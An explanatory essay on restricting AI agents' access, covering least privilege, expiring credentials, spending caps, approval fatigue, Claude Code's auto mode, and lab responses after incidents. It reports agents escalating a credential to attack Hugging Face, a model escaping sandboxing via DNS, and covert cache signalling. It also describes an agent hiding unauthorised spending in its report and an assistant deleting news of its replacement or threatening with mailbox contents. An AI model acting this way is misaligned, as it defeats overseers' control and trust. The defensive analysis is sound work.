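An agent usually can't turn one unauthorised action into a lasting loss of control without access that somebody has granted it. Security engineers worked out how to limit such access long before AI agents existed.

A firm can use most of these limits without knowing why its agent might misbehave. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* covers mistakes, overreach, conflicting goals and hijacking, and the response to each is to block the action. Malicious operators are harder to deal with because they can leave out any limits that get in their way.

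### Least privilege

Giving each task only the access it needs, known as least privilege, has been an ideal of computer security since Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about it in 1975. Companies gave employees access by role instead, because nobody could reset a person's rights every time she started a new task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make per-task access practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work.

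*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the rule into five levels. When a customer asks to renew, the firm could apply them like this:

- The assistant gets tools for reading mail, looking up customers, finding price lists and sending replies, but none for issuing refunds.
- It can use each tool only at a step that needs it, so it can't send anything while it is still looking for the price list.
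- It can look up only the customer who wrote, and reply only to her address.
- The database returns her discount but not her bank details.
- If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, that agent gets only the access its part requires.

Read-only access is a simpler limit that stops the assistant from overwriting records, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. It doesn't stop leaks, because the assistant can still send out what it reads.

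Someone also has to decide what a task needs. A task like "Tidy up the customer database" could justify almost any access, and an attacker who can influence the wording of a task may be able to widen the permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) is about how permissions that look safe for each agent can be unsafe together. If one agent can read salaries and another can email customers, a message from the first to the second may be enough to cause a leak.

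The firm also cannot rely on an agent that has both a narrow tool and a broad one to pick the narrow one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a test called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

The paper on task-based permissions concludes that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That is true of that credential, but the agent may find another, as PocketOS's did, or use a weak one to get a stronger one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents doing the latter before they attacked Hugging Face. They had a shared credential meant only for reading from an internal service. On 26 June they used a flaw in how the service renewed tokens to get an administrator's token, and then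 created two administrator accounts.

### Credentials that expire and money that runs out

A short-lived credential works only for one task and expires soon afterwards. If PocketOS's token had expired once the company had set up its web domains, it would have been useless to the coding agent that found it. Short lifetimes also reduce what a thief can do with a stolen token, but they don't help much against an action that takes only seconds while the token is still valid, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

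Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff by the password company 1Password, in which 40% of the developers said they gave agents access that lasts after the task ends. But access that expires can also cause failures. One network administrator in the survey blamed a major outage on an agent using an expired credential, which nobody noticed until systems failed.

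A spending cap limits the damage without anyone judging whether each payment is proper. If the firm's payment service lets the assistant refund at most £100 at a time and £500 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for five working days costs no more than £2,500. The daily limit matters because an agent can split a large payment into small ones, as Llama did in the simulated bank. The payment service itself has to enforce the cap and record the spending. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an agent that left its unauthorised spending out of its report.

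### Practice copies and ways back

In an isolated test environment, an agent works on a copy of the live system, and someone checks the result before it is applied to the original. This would have saved Testa Plumbing's record, if the assistant's credential didn't also work on the live database. PocketOS had a test environment, but its agent found a token that could reach everything. Some work can't be done in a copy, such as replying to a customer's renewal request.

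For live systems, the firm can make actions reversible. The database could keep deleted records for a week, and the mail service could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes. These delays only help if someone notices the mistake in time.

Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices, but only if the agent can't delete the backups too. A firm should therefore keep them under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't access. Backups can restore a deleted database, whatever caused the deletion, but they can't undo the theft of data.

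### Asking a person first

Human approval seems to be the most general safeguard, since a person can recognise dangers that no rule covers, but people stop paying attention when an agent asks too often (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

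In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, in which a second model judges risky actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results. The testers also had no code or data of their own at stake, so an engineer looking after her own company's database might read more carefully than they did.

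Auto mode is weaker against an agent that is trying too hard to help. In a test of 52 overeager actions based on real sessions, an earlier version missed 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

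People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that a firm should ask for fewer and broader approvals. Instead of approving 60 separate emails, the manager could approve one list each morning showing which customer will get which price list. A program would then have to block any email that didn't match the list, because otherwise the assistant could still send something she hadn't approved.

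### Limits the agent can't forget

A harness can store the limits separately and add them to the model's input at every step, which can prevent the kind of forgetting that FORGE-BENCH tested. However, an agent can still read a rule and break it.

To limit what an agent can reach, the operator needs an allow-list, a short list of the systems and data the agent may use and the actions it may take. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, points out that an allow-list holds even when the agent misbehaves, because software outside the agent enforces it. The operator has to keep the list where the agent can't edit it. If the list were a file on a shared drive that the agent could write to, the agent could change the list to finish a task.

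### An identity for each agent

If the assistant signs in as the manager, any record it deletes appears in the log as deleted by her. If it has its own account, she can see what it did and cancel its access without locking herself out. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% said their organisations couldn't clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% gave an agent its own identity, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. Some did more than one. Aembit, which paid for the survey, sells software for managing agents' access.

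Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would also let outside services recognize when they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Investigators could then trace harm to the agent's user, although a criminal would try to hide or fake the identifier. Chan and colleagues warn that such measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The assistant needs its own identity before the firm can give it narrower rights than the manager has, although an identity alone doesn't block any action.

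### The five routes again

The examples that introduced the five routes show what a firm could stop with these limits:

| What happens | What would stop it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| By mistake, the assistant overwrites the wrong customer's entry | Read-only access to the database | It emails a customer the wrong price list |
| It uses a colleague's password to open a forbidden folder | Passwords that expire, or a second login step | It finds a credential that still works |
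| It deletes the message about its replacement | A mail tool that can't delete | It uses something in the mailbox as a threat |
| The owner tells it to send false invoices | Nothing that the owner controls | A bank or invoicing service may notice |
| A hidden instruction makes it send out the customer database | Access to the sender's own record only | The attacker impersonates a customer and gets her record |

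Limits are most dependable against honest mistakes, because an agent that has simply confused two customers won't look for a way around them.

### Why access accumulates

Restricting an agent's access also limits the tasks it can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises the open problem reports for one software project. The agent needs only two read-only tools, and an access token limited to reading that project would have prevented a known attack. But the user's next task is to repair a failing build, which requires the agent to write code, and the task after that may involve a different project. The user can either issue a new token for each task or create one that covers everything.

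Firms usually choose the broad token because too little access makes a task fail that day and someone complains, while too much causes no problem until there is an accident or an attack. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

The same thing happens with approvals. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the people using Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval each time. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

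Agents also inherit access that people have already accumulated. Microsoft (2021) found that over 90% of the accounts it examined, at more than 150 organisations, used less than 5% of their permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2.4 million workers, who had an average of 1,500 permissions each and used about 60 of them in 90 days. Some of the unused permissions may be necessary, since a manager who adds a new accountant once a year still needs the right to do it. An employee may do no harm with her unused permissions for years because she has forgotten that she has them, but an agent that signs in as her may try them all when a task gets difficult.

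Firms are more confident that they limit their agents' access than their own answers justify. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). In another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. Companies that sell security products paid for or carried out several of these surveys, and respondents may not know what their agents can reach, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the surveys' findings are consistent.

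As a compromise, an agent could start with very little access and ask for more when a task requires it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with phone apps, which have to ask before they use the camera, and with computers on which a user gets extra rights for one job and then loses them. But users would have to answer each of an agent's requests, which brings back approval fatigue. Designers therefore have to measure how often such a system wrongly refuses an agent and how much work it makes for users, as well as how many attacks it stops.

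### What the AI companies changed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and uses a stored copy of the web instead, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

Even so, a model found a way out on 20 September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses. OpenAI paused this training until 1 October and had its own agents search for other gaps. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found flaws in "almost every one" of the remaining services that gave them limited internet access. They also found a way for agents on separate machines to signal each other through the processor's memory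 cache. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors detecting it.

Complete isolation isn't feasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI has therefore added other safeguards, including separate controls for the sandbox and the surrounding network, so a flaw in one shouldn't open the other. It also expects staff to pause the activity if they get an urgent alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools.

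Anthropic admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment has no internet access, to keep API keys outside it, and to make sure the task has a solution. It also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false. Anthropic had begun to strengthen its own systems in April, before it knew of the incidents. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it.

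A small firm can't use hundreds of billions of tokens to look for flaws, as OpenAI did, but it can copy the last of Anthropic's measures by allowing the assistant's software to contact only the model's supplier, the mail service, the drive and the database. The assistant could still leak data by email or by sharing a file, but not through a website the attacker chose.

### Rules and standards

Few rules govern what an operator may connect to an agent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for companies that develop the most capable models. Signatories to that chapter agree to assess the risk of losing control of their models and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A firm that only connects someone else's model to its customer database has no duties under the Code.

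*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more specific about access, though it has no legal force. Under its guidance on least privilege, developers should tie an agent's permissions to its current task, not its lasting identity. Firms that deploy agents should require fresh authorisation for anything outside that task, and cloud companies should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

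Other rules hold people responsible for what AI does. According to Nandakumara, financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to answer for a firm's AI, and courts and regulators have consistently held the firm responsible, not the vendor. The prospect of being blamed for an accident gives someone a reason to cancel an agent's unused permissions, but only when it is clear who is responsible.

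If firms had to report serious accidents, including what access the agent had, regulators could learn which permissions cause the most trouble. The EU's Code won't create this duty for ordinary firms, and the United Nations panel's request for aviation-style reporting has not yet been adopted.

### An AI that doesn't act

Access limits restrict what an agent can do, and Bengio and colleagues would also remove its goals. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would estimate their own uncertainty. If someone asked whether a drug was safe, the system would give a probability and would have no goal for what happened next.

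To keep the system from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues propose training it towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. They would also ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise its forecast of an election, for example, might change the result and so come true. They expect more computing power to bring such a system's probabilities closer to the correct ones, but think it makes agents more prone to deception.

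They suggest three uses: helping scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and checking what agents propose to do. For the third use, the office assistant would submit each action to the Scientist AI before carrying it out. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a level that people had set.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, and no one has yet shown that a very capable system can stay free of goals. Even if one can, someone could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve their aim and having a simple program carry out the answer. A malicious operator would have a strong reason to do this, so the developer would still have to control who used the system and how.

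Competition is another difficulty. A firm that wants its email answered overnight will buy an agent that can do it, as Bengio's own argument about competition implies. Bengio and colleagues propose the checking role partly because they accept that people may build agents anyway.

Someone has to specify what counts as harm for a checker, which raises the same problem as in the argument about imperfect goals. An error in that definition would probably be less dangerous in a checker than in an agent, because a checker only makes bad judgements and doesn't pursue anything. Small risks can also add up. Suppose the firm blocks every action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the assistant takes 1,000 actions that each fall just below that limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm is still about 10%. A stricter limit would reduce that chance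 but block more of the assistant's work.
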